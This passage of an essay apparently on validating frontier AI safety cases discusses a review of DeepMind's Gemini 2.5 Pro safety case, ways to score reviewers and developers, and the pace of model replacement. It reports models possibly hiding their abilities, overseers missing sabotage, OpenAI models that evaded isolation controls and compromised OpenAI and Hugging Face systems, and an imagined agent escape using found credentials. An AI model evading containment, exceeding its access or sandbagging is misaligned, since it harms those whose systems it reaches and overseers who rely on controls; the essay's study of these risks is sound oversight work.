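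DeepMind did not say how confident it was in the top claim. The reviewers recommend asking developers to state their confidence, or at least to list the weakest parts of the argument. Ideally, reviewers would identify the weakest parts themselves, and perhaps judge the remaining risk, before seeing the developer's view. This is sound advice for the same reason that a panel should give its verdict before seeing a formula's score. Researchers could easily measure the benefit by showing some reviewers a developer's confidence figure of 95 per cent before they read a safety case, showing others a figure of 60 per cent, and comparing their verdicts with those of reviewers who saw no figure.

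### What would show that the review was right?

The reviewers criticised the safety argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not claim that the model was dangerous. The continued absence of a catastrophe caused by the model would therefore be almost no evidence of whether they were right, so their objections need separate checks.

| Objection | Possible check |
|---|---|
| **The top claim is broader than the argument** | Read both and compare them |
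| **People under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm** | Agree on a definition of severe harm, then look at past incidents |
| **The model may have hidden its abilities** | Train it to do its best, and see whether its scores rise |
| **The tests left out memory and tools** | Repeat them with memory and tools |
| **Human overseers may miss sabotage** | Have a team attempt harmless sabotage and count how much the overseers catch |

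Anyone can confirm the first objection in a few minutes. Checking the others takes experiments, some of which are practical, partly because DeepMind released its tests. If the same model passed them once it had memory and tools, the reviewers would have been right that the original results did not carry over to realistic use. If it still failed, their doubt would be weaker but not refuted, since a more skilful team might get it to pass. These experiments require access to the old model. Checks for hidden abilities would themselves need validation, for example on models with implanted objectives.

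The method's contribution is harder to judge. The reviewers conclude that Assurance 2.0 helped them find important problems, but Robin Bloomfield, one of its two developers, was on the team, and no other team reviewed the same safety case without it. The reviewers also report that many of the problems were already evident after the first unstructured reading, at least when they pooled their notes. However, they had studied the framework the week before, so it may have influenced even that reading. Members with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted more problems at this stage, which is encouraging, but the benchmark was the same team's later work.

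The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach it took from Nancy Leveson. This counteracts the bias of a developer who wants the opposite conclusion, but it probably produces more false alarms. A blind review of a repaired version would show how many false alarms the approach produces. Comparing the team's results with those of a second team that relied on careful reading alone would show whether the framework had added anything.

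### Proposals for judging confidence and understanding

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which Stephen Barrett co-wrote before leading the DeepMind review, applies Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model cannot help with cyber attacks. Barrett and his co-authors found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, though trying to do so could improve the safety case. They also proposed using a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models to make reproducible estimates of the probabilities of the lowest-level claims. But similar models can make the same mistake, so someone would still have to check the panel's estimates against claims whose truth later became known.

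Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think the trouble starts with what developers put into their safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they object that frontier AI safety cases mostly argue, after a model has been built, that tests found nothing dangerous. They write that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that tests such as firing birds at the engines are only one part of the safety argument. They want AI safety cases to begin with a hazard assessment, cover training choices, and continue until the developer retires the model. They also criticise an earlier AI safety argument for attaching evidence to a claim without explaining why it supports the claim, which is one of the faults the DeepMind reviewers found. Both groups follow the same safety engineering conventions, so their agreement is weaker evidence for this criticism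 than it appears.

Feakins and colleagues support their proposals by appealing to established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that AI developers who borrow the name of the safety case without its techniques lose their main justification for using it. That is a fair criticism of the developers. But in 2021 one of the three, Ibrahim Habli, had found with other colleagues that there was little empirical evidence of what safety cases achieve in those industries. A departure from traditional practice does not show that an AI safety case is less accurate, although omitting a hazard assessment is a serious gap by almost any standard.

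In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a safety case may no longer prove that anyone understands the system, because developers work under time pressure and can have AI write convincing documents. They propose that the executive who makes the decision should have to show that he or she understands the decision, how it was framed, the system in its setting, and the reasons for thinking the system safe. For each, the executive would have to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and also state what he or she does not understand.

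Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that applying it changed the decision, the system and the safety argument, which suggests that the method gives people something useful to do. They also devised tests of an executive's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone, so their work does not show that executives who pass will make better decisions.

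Prediction is the easiest of the five abilities to check against facts. Before a trial, an executive could estimate how often an agent will exceed its permissions or how long staff will take to stop it. If people who did well on the other tests also made better predictions, that would be some evidence that those tests measure understanding rather than fluency.

### The incidents of 2026

Most of these checks require new experiments, but some unplanned outcomes also occurred in 2026. By August every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The best-known incident happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's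 research infrastructure and some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

The incident contradicted any claim that those controls would contain those models. Containment is a much clearer criterion than "acceptably safe", because a model either crossed the boundary or did not. If OpenAI had published its argument for the controls and the reviewers' verdicts beforehand, we could now check which reviewers had doubted the part that failed. An argument reconstructed afterwards would have the same hindsight problems as the one for Guam. The incident also provides little evidence about whether OpenAI's released models are safe with their normal safeguards on.

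In April 2026 the DeepMind reviewers described an imagined safety test in which an agent gets out of a badly configured environment, finds credentials and establishes itself on outside computers. They rated this as moderately plausible at Google. Three months later OpenAI disclosed a similar event. The match is not exact, since the reviewers imagined an employee granting excessive permissions, while OpenAI's models circumvented existing controls. The reviewers had also described many other routes to harm, and picking out the one that resembles a later event makes any forecaster look good. They deserve some credit, but a proper score would need a probability for each route, a deadline and a rule for deciding what counts as a match.

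Public statements by companies are often too vague to score in this way. Axios reported in August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. The statement has a date, but people could disagree about whether a later incident was that kind of misbehaviour. *openai has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, makes a related complaint about OpenAI's promise to halt development until its safeguards meet a "Critical" standard. OpenAI had not published the standard, so outsiders could not tell whether its safeguards met it. The post calls on companies to publish their criteria before they make such decisions.

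A company that fears helping attackers could instead give an outside assessor a dated copy of each containment argument, to be opened after an agreed period. It should include the arguments for every test environment, even those that no model escapes from, because these would supply the comparison cases. If there were enough escapes, researchers could run a case-control study, which accident records rarely allow. They would have to count several escapes through the same weakness as one, and use independent monitoring to catch escapes that a company misses or does not report.

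### Rapid replacement

DeepMind expected its safety case to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for up to four months. This short period helps validation because reviewers could learn within months which claims had failed. If ten developers each released three models a year and published 20 testable claims about each one, reviewers would have 600 claims to score every year. Claims about the same model tend to fail together, but even with a correlation of 0.3 between them, the 600 would provide about as much evidence as 90 independent claims, and pump regulators have no comparable source of evidence.

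However, reviewers also have less time. The DeepMind safety case appeared in May 2025 and the review in April 2026, long after the four months were over. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* documents that outside testers often have to work much faster. METR had two weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those teams tested models rather than reviewing whole arguments. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, so six people working full time might have finished in three weeks, if they could have divided the work while keeping the stages that depended on one another.

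Results about reviewers can also go out of date, as the Illinois parole table did when violation rates fell. A reviewer who judged correctly that last year's models were not hiding their abilities may be wrong about this year's. The skill of noticing when a top claim is broader than its evidence should last longer, because it depends less on what models can do. Researchers could measure how long each skill lasts by scoring the same reviewers on several generations of models, as Ohlin did with successive years of parolees.

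Models that a developer has already replaced may be the best material for such a study. The developer has less reason to keep the models' safety cases secret, and other teams have had time to discover what the models could do. People who haven't followed those discoveries, or language models trained before those discoveries, could judge the original arguments.
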